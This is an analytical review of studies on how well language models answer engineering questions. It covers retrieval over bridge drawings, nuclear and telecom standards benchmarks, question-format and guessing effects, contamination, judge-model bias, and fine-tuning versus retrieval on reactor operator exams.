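| Document | Closed-book | RAG | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall protection drawings for one bridge | 1.70 | 4.07 | 2.37 |
| State manual on acceptance testing | 1.83 | 3.25 | 1.42 |
| Federal guide to traffic-sign sheeting | 2.30 | 4.43 | 2.13 |
| OSHA scaffold guide | 2.78 | 3.87 | 1.09 |
| Asphalt specifications for one project | 2.80 | 4.29 | 1.49 |
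| OSHA construction digest | 3.49 | 4.04 | 0.55 |
| OSHA fall protection quiz | 3.82 | 4.61 | 0.79 |

The correlation between the closed-book score and the gain is −0.83. Samsami and Sayed take this to mean that documents help most where public training text contains the least information, as with drawings for a single bridge. That is plausible and fits what is known about rare facts, but the correlation partly follows from arithmetic, because the gain is the RAG score minus the closed-book score. If retrieval had raised the score for every document to 4.1, the correlation would be −1 regardless of why the closed-book scores were low.

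Two documents also complicate the explanation, because the size of the gain depends both on what the model lacks and on whether the search finds it. The federal sign guide is a national publication, yet the models lacked most of its content and gained almost as much as on the bridge drawings. They lacked nearly as much of the state manual as of the drawings but gained much less, apparently because the manual's long, cross-referenced procedures made the right passage hard to retrieve.

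### The tie-off cable

The drawings produced the largest gain. The cable question, "What diameter tie off cable is used for fall protection?", comes from them. Without the drawings, Claude gave 5/8 inch as the standard diameter and attributed it to OSHA and to ANSI/ASSE, a private series of safety standards. GPT gave a typical range of 5/16 to 3/8 inch but noted that the diameter could vary. Gemini answered that there is no single standard diameter and that it depends on the design of the particular system. The engineer scored these answers 1, 3 and 1 for accuracy. With the retrieved chunks, all three models answered 3/8 inch and scored 5.

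Samsami and Sayed count all three closed-book answers as wrong, but US regulations suggest a different reading. The federal rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Fall protection systems criteria and practices*, sets no diameter for these cables. It requires horizontal lifelines to have a design supervised by a qualified person and a safety factor of at least two, and vertical lifelines to have a breaking strength of 5,000 pounds. A rope's strength depends on its material and construction as well as its thickness. OSHA (2004), in a letter to a union rigging coordinator, likewise left the clips, anchor points, post spacing and tightness of a horizontal lifeline to the qualified person.

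Gemini's answer was therefore correct for the question as worded, which doesn't mention the bridge. It still received the lowest possible mark, the same as Claude's, which was a hallucination at least in naming OSHA as a source. An inspector who read Gemini's answer would look for the drawing, while one who trusted Claude's might reject a cable that matched the design.

### Refusals, retrieval and model size

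The paper includes closed-book answers to two more questions about the drawings. The first was which engineer the second drawing names, and all three models replied that they could not say. The second was the load rating of planks at a seven-foot spacing. Claude and Gemini asked for more information, and GPT listed factors that affect the rating. All six replies received a score of 1.

Samsami and Sayed call refusal "the safe failure" and fabrication the dangerous one, but the 56–64% figure combines the two. The combined score may even rank fabrication above refusal. If the judge gives a refusal 1 for both relevance and accuracy, the refusal can score at most 2.0, compared with 3.0 for a fluent fabrication.

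The paper also states that closed-book models "rarely declined to answer", but at least five of the nine closed-book answers it prints are refusals, and only one gives a single wrong figure. All nine concern the drawings, about which the models had the least information, so refusals may have been rarer on other questions. Without a count of refusals, readers can't tell how many of the unacceptable answers would have misled an inspector.

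The question about the engineer also shows that failures with retrieval are hard to diagnose. Given the chunks, Claude and GPT correctly answered "Lochner", but Gemini replied that the information did not list the engineer for the second drawing. Samsami and Sayed attribute this to the relevant text not being among Gemini's top-ranked chunks. But they describe a ranking that depends only on the question, so all three models should have received the same five chunks. More probably, Gemini required an explicit link between the engineer and the drawing, since a chunk could contain Lochner's name without identifying the drawing.

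The test made retrieval easier than it would be in practice, because the software searched only the document that contained the answer. An inspector who doesn't know where a rule is written needs to search the whole library, and that search might return a federal rule when the project specification is stricter. Scores would probably drop under those conditions, but the study cannot show how much.

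The models' size probably had the opposite effect on the measured gain. Larger models should have learned more of the widely published safety rules, which would raise their closed-book scores and leave less for documents to add. Their advantage would be much smaller on the bridge drawings, which exist only as scans with no machine-readable text and are unlikely to have entered any model's training data in usable form.

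### How question format moves the score

The Connecticut questions were open, so the models had to write their own answers. Many engineering tests use yes/no or multiple-choice questions instead, because software can grade them cheaply. Scores from different formats are not comparable, partly because of guessing. If a question has g as its chance of a correct random guess, the usual correction for an observed accuracy p is

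corrected accuracy = (p − g)/(1 − g)

An accuracy of 80% becomes 73% with four options and only 60% with two.

In *NuclearQAv2*, Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues (2026) tested nine models closed-book on nuclear engineering. The test has 750 yes/no questions, 206 that require a number and 283 that require a few words. The table shows results for five of the models, and its second column applies the correction above to their yes/no results.

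| Model | Yes/no | Yes/no, corrected | Numeric | Short verbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.9% | 59.8% | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.6% | 59.2% | 79.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.1% | 46.1% | 67.0% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.7% | 43.5% | 47.1% | 48.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | −23.4% | 3.1% | 51.6% |

In the results of Yuchi and colleagues, only three of the nine models do best on yes/no questions, and none do after the correction, although the paper concludes that most models do. The ranking of the models also changes with question format. GPT-5.2 had the highest score on the verbal questions, at 82.3%, but got 66.5% on the numeric ones, well behind the openly available gpt-oss-120B.

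Some of the differences come from the grading. Mistral scored 38% on yes/no questions, which is worse than random guessing, so the score probably doesn't reflect its knowledge of physics. The test required the answer to be inside a formatting command and to match the reference exactly, so a correct "yes" in the wrong form could be marked wrong. The printed settings for numeric questions stop generation at the first full stop, which would cut 0.72 to 0. If the researchers used those settings, the test marked some correct decimals wrong.

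The numeric questions also allow an error of 15%. That is reasonable for calculations with rounded constants, but far too loose for a requirement in a standard. If a standard requires 50 mm, an answer of 45 mm is off by 10% and would still be marked correct.

NuclearQAv2 uses different questions in each format, so it cannot isolate the effect of format. Measuring that effect requires asking the same question in two ways, as the Connecticut study did with documents. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with 670 atmospheric science problems in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. Models either chose one of four options or wrote a program that computed the answer.

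GPT-5.5 chose the right option 80.1% of the time, or 73.5% after correction for guessing. When it had to compute the answer, it came within 20% of the correct value on only 53.0% of the problems. Across six models, the gap between the corrected multiple-choice score and the score on computed answers was 20 to 39 points. Removing faulty answer keys reduced the gap to 12 to 27 points. One reason for the gap, seen in the models' responses, is that a model would often calculate a badly wrong value and then pick the nearest option, sometimes after noting that its result was not on the list.

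The same pattern appears outside calculation. *GPQA-Diamond* is a set of difficult science questions that normally come with answer options. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) removed the options, and average accuracy across 11 models fell from 66% to 51%. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), accuracy on current news fell from 86.9% with options to about 70% without them, although the chatbots' ranking stayed much the same.

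Even so, a format that makes guessing easier does not always produce higher scores. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested models on Scrum, a project management method. The models got about 94% on multiple-choice questions with one right answer and 87.5% on true/false questions, which are easier to guess. Each format had only 32 questions, and the two sets were different, so some of the gap may be due to difficulty.

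Guessing also reduces the measured benefit of documents. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers unaided and 90% with documents, and guesses among four options when it does not know. It will score 40 + 15 = 55% closed-book and 90 + 2.5 = 92.5% with documents. The measured gain is 37.5 points instead of the true 50, because the model guesses correctly on a quarter of the questions it cannot answer. On a yes/no test, the measured gain would shrink to 25 points. A small gain on a multiple-choice test can therefore mean a larger one in practice, where engineers rarely supply the options.

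### Test questions in the training data

A model may also score well because its training data included the questions, a problem known as contamination. NuclearQAv2 draws on a single textbook published in 1977 and uses the book's exercises for its numeric questions. Those exercises, and perhaps worked solutions to them, may have been in a model's training data.

For calculations, researchers can test for contamination by changing the numbers. Ran and colleagues did this for 346 problems in a separate textbook set, writing five new versions of each and recalculating the answers. No model did significantly worse on the new versions. They treat this result as a limit on the size of any effect and do not claim that contamination was absent.

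This check doesn't work for facts that must be looked up, since the cable on the drawing is 3/8 inch and no other value is correct. Researchers can instead use new or obscure documents, as Samsami and Sayed partly did. Contamination would raise a model's closed-book score and make documents appear less useful. In the Connecticut study, that risk is greatest for the OSHA quiz, which OSHA publishes with its answer key and on which the unaided models scored highest.

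### Bias in judge models

Open answers avoid the problems of multiple choice, but they need a grader. NuclearQAv2 used a judge model for its verbal questions and did not compare it with human experts. In the printed code, the judge is GPT-J-6B, a 2021 model much weaker than most of the models it would grade.

Stronger judges also have biases. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. Because all eight models ranked the same text, an answer's quality alone could not create a difference. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average.

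Self-preference can extend to related models, which matters for the Connecticut study. To avoid self-preference, Samsami and Sayed used a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that was not one of the tested models. But they did test Claude Haiku 4.5, which comes from the same developer and model family. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured how often judges passed an answer on a criterion it had failed. When grading computer code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made this mistake 1.62 times as often for Haiku 4.5 as for unrelated models. The ratio was 1.10 in a test of following instructions, which could be due to chance, and 0.89 in medical conversations.

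The Connecticut results show no obvious favouritism towards Haiku, since GPT-4o mini had a slightly higher average in every condition. The paired design also helps, because if the judge adds the same bonus to Haiku's answers with and without documents, the difference between the two scores doesn't change.

A preference for short or long answers would not cancel in this way, because documents can change an answer's length. Most of the judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. If Sonnet 4.6 does too, it may have marked down long, hedged closed-book replies partly for their length. Such a preference could explain at most part of the gain, because the engineer's marks for the cable answers also rose sharply when the models had the drawings. Using several judges from different developers reduces such biases, although Pombal and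 colleagues found that a majority vote did not completely remove self-preference.

### Counting wrong answers and abstentions separately

Even a perfect judge would leave the problem of the refusals. Consider two models, with invented results on 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 55 | 5 | 42% |
| B | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% |

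Both models have an accuracy of 40%, but model A will give an inspector more than five times as many false answers as model B. With a three-point penalty for errors, as in the threshold rule for guessing, A scores −125 and B scores +10. If a study reports all three counts, readers can apply the penalty that suits their work, which will be higher for a safety line than for the colour of a sign.

The counts would also show how often retrieval turns abstentions into correct answers, which saves the inspector a search, and how often it turns false answers into correct ones, which prevents mistakes on site. The Connecticut averages cannot distinguish these benefits, or separate abstentions from false answers among the failures that remained with RAG. Gemini had the most of these failures, but its printed example was a statement that the information was missing, which would send an inspector back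 to the drawings. Long answers need to be counted claim by claim, because a single reply can give the right diameter and the wrong breaking strength.

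## Telecom standards: a document store, web search, and both together

The Connecticut study searched only the document that contained the answer. Telecoms engineers usually have to search many documents, because the rules for mobile networks are spread across thousands of specifications that refer to one another and change often. Bornea and colleagues tested a store of these specifications, live web search, and both together on the same questions. Newer systems also follow cross-references and distinguish current clauses from outdated ones.

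### Why mobile network standards are hard to search

The standards come from the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), an association of seven standards bodies, including ETSI in Europe and CCSA in China. These standards define how phones and networks must behave so that equipment from different manufacturers works together. 3GPP sorts them by subject into 18 series, numbered 21 to 38. TS 38.214, for example, is a technical specification in series 38, which covers 5G radio.

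3GPP publishes its specifications in successive releases and keeps correcting older releases after opening newer ones. Each change requires a Change Request, a public document that gives the new wording, the reason for the change and the consequences of not making it. Dong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Revision Is the Evidence*, collected 212,406 approved requests from 2008 to mid-2025. In the 112 specifications with at least one security-related change, the clauses they traced averaged 15.9 versions across 3.2 releases. Two versions may differ by only a few words, which makes their embeddings almost identical, so cosine similarity can't reliably pick the right one.

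The specifications also avoid repeating information. Manvattira, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSpecs*, give the example of a clause in TS 38.211 that defines a feature but leaves its operating conditions to TS 38.214. A search may return the definition, which closely resembles the question, and miss the condition that answers it. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CellularS2-Bench*, add that important details are often in tables and figures, which many systems discard.

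### How Telco-oRAG answers a question

Telco-oRAG, published in May 2025, extends Telco-RAG, an earlier system by the same group that searched only the standards. In the main experiments, GPT-3.5 performs every step that needs a language model.

The model first rephrases the question to remove typing errors and unclear wording. Software then looks for abbreviations and technical terms in the question and appends their definitions from 3GPP's official vocabulary. Bornea and colleagues give the example "What role does PCRF play in QoS control?" Adding "Policy and Charging Rules Function" moves the question's embedding closer to those of passages about charging rules, because an embedding model can infer little from "PCRF" alone.

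The expanded question goes both to public search engines, whose results the model filters for relevance, and to the standards store.

A small neural network called a router chooses which series of standards to search. Bornea and colleagues had a language model write a short summary of each of the 18 series and converted the summaries to embeddings. The router takes the question's embedding and its similarity to each summary, and estimates how relevant each series is. The team trained it on 30,000 questions written from 500 documents, each labelled with the series it came from.

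The router's first choice was the labelled series 51.3% of the time, but its top five included that series for 88.3% of questions. GPT-4o scored 85.6% on the same task. Telco-oRAG loads only the top five series, which cut median memory use from 2.3 to 1.25 gigabytes. As a result, the store search misses the source document for roughly one question in nine, although another series may contain the same information.

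The system then searches the chosen series twice. After the first search, the model reads the retrieved passages and writes several draft answers, which the software adds to the query for the second search:

first query = question + definitions

second query = question + definitions + draft answers

A draft answer can help the second search even if it is wrong. Suppose an engineer asks how long a 5G phone waits for a reply to its registration request, and the draft is "timer T3510, 10 seconds". The correct value is 15 seconds, but the draft adds the term "T3510", which is missing from the question and appears in the table that gives the value. A draft that named the wrong timer would lead the second search to the wrong tables, so the method depends on the first search finding something relevant.

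The final prompt contains the question, the definitions, the retrieved passages and then the question again. Accuracy rose until the passages reached about 2,000 tokens and then levelled off, whereas it fell beyond about 1,500 tokens when the question was stated only once. Replacing a computer-readable layout with a conversational one added 4.6 percentage points on average, more than the second search did.

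### Web search compared with the standards store

The main comparison used 1,840 multiple-choice questions about 3GPP standards. Some cover exact specifications, and others, labeled "overview" questions in the study, cover the standards in general. The store held only Release 18 documents.

| Condition | Specifications | Overview |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, unaided | 53.6% | 55.7% |
| GPT-3.5 with web search | 65.6% | 70.3% |
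| GPT-3.5 with the standards store (Telco-RAG) | 75.4% | 78.9% |
| GPT-3.5 with both (Telco-oRAG) | 76.2% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4, unaided | 63.4% | 68.2% |

A later passage in the paper swaps the two unaided GPT-3.5 scores, giving 55.7% for specifications and 53.6% for overview questions. The overall scores show that the table is right. GPT-4's overall score of 65.0% fits its two separate scores only if about two thirds of the questions concern specifications. With that weighting, the GPT-3.5 scores in the table average 54.3%, which matches the overall figure in the paper, while the swapped scores average 55.0%.

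Web search helped a bit more than half as much as the document store. It added 12.0 points on specifications and 14.6 on overview questions, compared with 21.8 and 23.2 for the store. With web search, GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than an unaided GPT-4, and there was no document collection to build or maintain. But the comparison favoured the store, because the questions came from 3GPP documents and the store contained little else.

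Combining both sources helped mainly with overview questions, where accuracy rose by another 5.0 points. The 0.8-point rise on specifications could easily be chance, since the set has only about 1,200 such questions. Web search may not account for all of even the larger rise between the last two GPT-3.5 rows, because Telco-oRAG also prepares its queries better than Telco-RAG and uses settings that the team had tuned.

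TeleQnA is a broader test, with 10,000 multiple-choice questions drawn from standards, research papers and a telecoms glossary. Its standards questions go beyond 3GPP. Web search did better than Telco-RAG's document store on standards overview questions but worse on specifications. The system that combined them had the highest accuracy in every category.

Coverage explains much of this. A store of 3GPP documents doesn't cover standards from other organisations, while the web has pages about most of them. The type of question matters too. Many articles and tutorials explain what a technology is for, so a search engine can find good answers to overview questions. The exact condition in a clause may appear only in the specification, often inside a long file that search engines index poorly. An engineer asking about a specific clause should therefore start with the standard itself, while one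 new to a topic may do better on the web.

These results have two large limits. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and had far less telecom knowledge than current models, so retrieval had more to add. The TeleQnA questions also supply up to five answer options. Correcting for guesses among five options raises every gain by a quarter, so the 22.6-point gain on specifications becomes about 28. Telco-oRAG at least keeps the options out of its searches, unlike the nuclear system of Hwang and colleagues.

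### Abbreviations and chunk size

Bornea and colleagues tested the glossary step on 500 questions about abbreviations and terminology. GPT-3.5 scored 80.2% unaided and 84.8% with ordinary retrieval. Telco-oRAG scored 90.8%, making less than half as many errors as the unaided model.

The team attributes this to better understanding of technical terms, but the test can't show how much of the gain comes from better searching. Telco-oRAG puts the definitions in the final prompt as well as in the query, so if a question asks what an abbreviation stands for, the prompt may contain the answer without any search. That is still a good reason for a company with its own abbreviations to supply a glossary, which costs very little.

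Chunk size had a smaller effect. The researchers compared chunks of 250 and 500 tokens on 2,000 questions, keeping the retrieved text at 2,000 tokens in total.

| Embedding model | Chunk size | One search | Two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 500 tokens | 74.0% | 77.4% |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 250 tokens | 77.0% | 79.5% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 500 tokens | 77.4% | 78.8% |
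| text-embedding-3-large | 250 tokens | 78.4% | 79.6% |

Smaller chunks did better in every pairing, by 0.8 to 3.0 points. Eight short passages can cover more places in the standards than four long ones. But halving the chunk size doubles the number of embeddings to store.

Smaller chunks improve the worst setup by 3.0 points, a second search by 3.4 and the newer embedding model by 3.4, but all three together improve it by only 5.6, less than their sum of 9.8. They seem to fix many of the same failed searches, so a developer who has made one of these changes can expect less from the next.

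Splitting documents at their headings may matter more than the number of tokens in each chunk. In *TelcoAI*, Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a basic retrieval system and added one component at a time. They used 41 questions written by experts and measured recall, the share of claims in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. Section-based chunks produced the largest improvement, raising recall from 0.63 to 0.72. Adding descriptions of diagrams and tables, together with the original images, produced the next largest, from 0.82 to 0.87. With so few questions, the individual gains of 0.01 to 0.03 between these two steps are not reliable. Recall also does not account for false statements that a model adds to an otherwise complete answer.

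### Following cross-references

DeepSpecs, the system built by Manvattira and colleagues, stores every clause with its specification number, clause number and version. After an ordinary search by meaning, software scans the retrieved text for phrases such as "see clause 5.1.6.4 of TS 38.214" and fetches that clause by its number. It also follows references in the fetched clauses, up to a set depth, then ranks everything it has collected by relevance to the question.

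The researchers tested this on passages from ten specifications. A language model and experts had judged which references were helpful for understanding each passage. DeepSpecs found 71% of those references, while Chat3GPP, a retrieval system for 3GPP documents that relies on ordinary search, found 23%. Most of what either system retrieved had not been judged helpful. The helpful share was 19% for DeepSpecs and 7% for Chat3GPP. Following references greatly increases the chance that the decisive clause reaches the prompt, but the model still has to pick it out from several others.

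TelcoAI breaks a complex question into simpler ones instead. For a question about how an interface changed between Releases 17 and 18, a language model writes a separate query for each part and extracts the release and specification numbers. The software then discards passages whose labels do not match those numbers. This filtering works only if the user names the release or the model infers it correctly. The extra steps raise the average response time from 6.7 seconds unaided to 11.8 seconds.

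### Finding the version in force

Dates alone don't identify the right version, because 3GPP maintains several releases at once. Suppose a Release 17 clause has versions from March and September 2024, and the same clause in Release 18 has a version from June. An engineer who asks about Release 17 equipment in July needs the March text, even though June's is newer. SpecGuard, the system built by Dong and colleagues, uses this rule for a question about release R at time t:

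version v is current if release(v) = R and p(v) ≤ t < p(v′)

Here p(v) is the publication date of version v, and v′ is the next version of that clause in the same release. If there is no later version, v remains current. The system hides everything approved or published after the date in question.

SpecGuard links each clause version to the one it replaced, to its counterpart in the next release, and to the Change Request that created it. The researchers tested it on 1,240 questions about these links. An answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly the right items. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with different kinds of help.

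| What the model received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 8.5% |
| Change Requests from ordinary retrieval | 28.8% |
| Change Requests, with the current version of each affected clause | 44.1% |
| SpecGuard's evidence, unordered | 51.7% |
| SpecGuard's evidence, sorted by date | 60.3% |
| SpecGuard's evidence, grouped by clause history | 73.4% |
| Full SpecGuard system | 75.2% |

Telco-RAG reached only 30.5% on this test, so a glossary and router do little for questions about revision history. In the three rows with SpecGuard's evidence, the model received the same records each time, but arranging them as a history of each clause raised accuracy by almost 22 points. Many of the errors with unordered evidence therefore occurred because the model failed to work out how the documents related to one another, which better searching alone would not have fixed.

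The test favors SpecGuard because the researchers generated the questions from the same network of links that the system searches. SpecGuard still led on 150 questions that experts wrote without seeing those links, scoring 68.7%. The strongest competing system, a much larger model given the same part of the network as plain text, scored 57.3%. Both systems scored lower than on the generated questions.

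A second test checked the version rule directly. For each of 300 clause revisions, the team asked the same question one day before and one day after the new version appeared. SpecGuard cited the correct version both times for 96.3% of the revisions, compared with 84.3% for the larger model. An ordinary accuracy test can easily miss answers based on a superseded clause, because they are well written, cite a genuine source and may have been correct the day before.

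SpecGuard also removes any claim that has no citation or presents an outdated version as current. In longer answers, 6.2% of its claims lacked support in either the evidence it received or the reference evidence, compared with 19.6% for ordinary retrieval and 41.2% for the unaided model. The removal step accounts for only a small part of this difference, because the figure was already 8.4% before removal.

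DeepSpecs compares adjacent versions of a specification line by line, then searches the Change Requests for the reason behind a change. Manvattira and colleagues tested this with 350 questions based on Change Requests. GPT-4o answered them using passages from either Chat3GPP or DeepSpecs, and a judge model compared each answer with one GPT-4o gave unaided. The aided answers won 59.3% of comparisons with passages from Chat3GPP and 77.0% with passages from DeepSpecs. Much of the difference may come from the documents rather than the search method. Specifications leave out the reasons for changes, so a system that searches only specifications is unlikely to find them.

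### Whether newer models still need the documents

Retrieval has less room to improve TeleQnA scores than it once did. Bornea and colleagues report unaided scores of 67.3% for GPT-3.5 and 74.9% for GPT-4. In January 2026, the *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset* listed 83.6% for GPT-5.2 and 84.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a sample of 1,000 questions, with standard errors of about 1.2 points. *TelecomGPT-R1* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives similar figures from September 2026, with 83.8% for GPT-5, 84.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 85.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

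A model that scores 85% unaided can gain at most 15 points from retrieval, compared with 33 for GPT-3.5. The limit is probably lower, because some of the answer key is wrong. Xie and colleagues found many inaccurate entries in TeleQnA and two related datasets, which language models had largely written, and corrected the entries they reused. Some of the rise in unaided scores may also come from models having trained on the questions, which have been public since 2023.

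None of these studies tested a 2026 frontier model on TeleQnA both with and without retrieval, so the size of the remaining gain is unknown. The best indication comes from older models. Ghosh and colleagues ran five of them on the 100 multiple-choice questions of another 3GPP test, TSpec-LLM:

| Model | Unaided | Basic retrieval | Chat3GPP | Gain with Chat3GPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 30% | 73% | 87% | 57 points |
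| Gemini 1.0 | 46% | 75% | 85% | 39 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 81% | 87% | 40 points |
| GPT-4 | 51% | 82% | 86% | 35 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 82% | 92% | 25 points |

With Chat3GPP, all five models scored between 85% and 92%, regardless of their scores without it. The gain therefore shrinks by almost one point for each point the unaided score rises. If this pattern continues, a model that already gets 85% of such questions right will gain only a few points.

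The pattern does not hold for the smallest models, which may be too weak to use the text they are given. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (2025) reports gains of 11.9 points for GPT-4o and 23 for a model with 14 billion parameters, but only 3 for one with 1.5 billion. Pasting in the full regulations barely helped GPT-4o. But in Connecticut, full documents worked slightly better than retrieved chunks, so the GPT-4o result does not apply to every kind of rulebook.

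The evidence for a shrinking gain is weaker on open questions. Manvattira and colleagues collected 573 questions from a practitioners' forum and an educational website, and again compared every answer with one from unaided GPT-4o. DeepSpecs raised the small Qwen3-4B's win rate from 34.4% to 71.2%, but GPT-4.1's only from 87.2% to 95.4%. The second gain looks much smaller partly because a win rate can't exceed 100%. GPT-4.1's odds of winning tripled, from about 7 wins per loss to about 21, while those of the older GPT-4o only doubled, from 1 to 2.1. Answer length may have influenced the judge in some of these comparisons, although GPT-4o's answers stayed almost the same length.

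Without documents, a larger model makes little difference on questions about revision history. In tests by Dong and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored 8.5% unaided, and DeepSeek-V3.1, which is many times larger, scored 13.4%. SpecGuard raised both scores by more than 60 points, to 75.2% and 76.8%.

Newer models still lack some facts about the standards. To create training examples, Wang and colleagues asked models including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro which 3GPP working group was responsible for a given topic, gave them the correct answer, and had them explain it. The models produced at least one valid explanation for only about half of the questions. The researchers then identified the missing or confused fact behind each failure and added it to the prompt, and the models produced at least one valid explanation for every question. The extra attempts may have helped a little, but the failures mostly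 concerned facts, such as which group owns a document.

Further training is another way to supply that knowledge. TelecomGPT-R1 is a family of open models that Wang and colleagues trained on 104,880 telecoms examples. Its largest version scored 91.2% on TeleQnA without retrieval, compared with 81.3% for the model they started from. The training data included public multiple-choice questions, and the team removed only exact matches with the test. Reworded versions of test questions may have remained, which would inflate the score.

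The leaderboard run by GSMA, the mobile operators' association, shows the same shift towards specialised models. Its top three models are all adapted to telecoms, according to Powell in *AT&T’s OTel 2.0 is now live*. Their lead is smaller than some published averages suggest. Wang and colleagues report an average of 89.6% over seven tests for TelecomGPT-R1, 14 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they gave their own models an easier version of the test on tables. Without that test, the lead is just under 10 points, and AT&T's much smaller telecoms model matches TelecomGPT-R1.

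A specialised model can still be out of date. Bornea and colleagues tested several systems, including two based on the small model Llama-3-8B, on questions about Release 18. One, trained further on 2,800 3GPP documents from various releases, scored 57.1%. The other, Chat3GPP, gave the model passages from Release 18 and scored 79.1%. The trained version might have done better with more text from that release.

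## The reactor operator examination: training compared with retrieval

Training can put a field's knowledge into a model's weights, but the trained model may still benefit from retrieval. Measuring that benefit requires testing one model on the same questions with neither training nor retrieval, with each alone, and with both. In July 2026, Hwang and colleagues published such a test on past licensing exams for US reactor operators. Training raised scores about twice as much as retrieval did, and the best system used both. Studies of river standards and chip design disagree about how much retrieval adds to a trained model, partly because some of them left out one or more of the four conditions.

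### The examination and the eight configurations

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who operate commercial reactors. From 1989 to 2021, candidates first took a 50-question multiple-choice exam on the fundamentals. The NRC's *Generic Fundamentals Examinations for Reactor Operators* lists 22 questions on components, 14 on reactor theory and 14 on thermodynamics. The pass mark was 80%, with no rounding up. Candidates who passed went on to an exam about their own plant, according to the NRC's *General Information*. The fundamentals exam did not cover plant-specific rules or emergency procedures.

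Hwang and colleagues used all the March exam papers from 2015 to 2021, seven for pressurised-water reactors and seven for boiling-water reactors. The public copies omit three questions, which leaves 697. The model was Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google with 31 billion parameters that accepts images as well as text. It runs on a single workstation, which matters to power companies that are not allowed to send plant documents to an outside service.

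The researchers tested the original model, a fine-tuned version and a version trained with retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT), which also puts retrieved passages in the prompt during training. They ran the original and fine-tuned models without retrieval, with retrieved chunks of fixed length, and with retrieved chunks that follow the documents' headings. RAFT is designed for use with retrieval, so they ran that version only with the two kinds of chunks, for a total of eight configurations.

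The document store held seven volumes of the US Department of Energy's Fundamentals Handbooks, which the NRC recommended to candidates. These volumes cover thermodynamics and fluid flow, instrumentation, and nuclear physics. BM25 selected four chunks for each question. The store did not include the department's handbooks on mechanical and electrical science, although components such as valves, pumps and circuit breakers make up the largest part of the examination. Adding those handbooks might have raised the scores further.

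The training questions came from the NRC's two banks of past questions, which hold 4,289 questions. Most examination questions came from the same banks, so a model trained on every bank question would have seen many of the answers. To prevent this, software compared the questions by their letters and digits alone, ignoring capitalization, and deleted any bank question that matched an examination question. This removed 711 questions and left 3,578.

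A stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, then received each remaining question with its correct answer and three handbook passages, and wrote a step-by-step explanation. One request failed, so Gemma trained on 3,577 explanations. Training a model on a stronger model's output is called distillation. Because the explanations drew on the handbooks, the fine-tuned model had learned some of their content before it searched them.

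### How far the gains overlap

| Configuration | Accuracy | Papers passed (of 14) | Questions without a figure | Questions with a figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, unaided | 51.94% | 0 | 47.24% | 71.32% |
| Original, fixed chunks | 62.27% | 0 | 62.21% | 62.50% |
| Original, heading-based chunks | 64.56% | 0 | 62.92% | 71.32% |
| Fine-tuned, unaided | 75.61% | 4 | 78.07% | 65.44% |
| Fine-tuned, fixed chunks | 79.77% | 8 | 82.53% | 68.38% |
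| Fine-tuned, heading-based chunks | 77.62% | 5 | 79.68% | 69.12% |
| RAFT, fixed chunks | 77.47% | 5 | 79.50% | 69.12% |
| RAFT, heading-based chunks | 75.47% | 4 | 78.79% | 61.76% |

If training and retrieval corrected entirely different errors, their gains would add up. With fixed chunks, they do not:

retrieval alone: 62.27 − 51.94 = 10.33 points

fine-tuning alone: 75.61 − 51.94 = 23.67 points

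sum of the two: 34.00 points

both together: 79.77 − 51.94 = 27.83 points

The shortfall is 6.17 points, or 43 questions, and rises to 10.6 points, or 74 questions, with heading-based chunks. Hwang and colleagues conclude that training on the bank questions had already supplied much of what the handbooks contain. This is likely, since the explanations drew on the same handbooks.

Some shortfall is inevitable, however, because the fine-tuned model has fewer errors left to correct. The original model got 335 questions wrong and the fine-tuned model 170. Retrieval with fixed chunks reduced the original model's errors by 72 (21%) and the fine-tuned model's by 29 (17%), so it was almost as effective after training as before. With heading-based chunks the reduction fell from 26% to 8%, so the overlap between training and retrieval is much clearer there.

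The number of papers passed exaggerates the difference between the systems, because a few extra correct answers can raise a paper's score above the 80% pass mark. If all the questions were equally hard, a model with 75.61% accuracy would pass about four of the 14 papers on average, and one with 79.77% would pass between seven and eight. The fine-tuned model's results were close to those averages, with four passes unaided and eight with fixed chunks. Human candidates scored about 91% on average, and about 96% of them passed, according to the NRC.

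### What the low starting score means

The original model's unaided score of 52% could reflect a lack of knowledge or trouble with the answer format. Hwang and colleagues marked a response as wrong if their software found no answer letter in it, then recalculated each score without such responses. The original model scored 51.9% both ways. Leaving out even one such response would have raised its score to 52.0%, so none of its 335 wrong answers came from a missing letter. No configuration had more than two responses without a letter.

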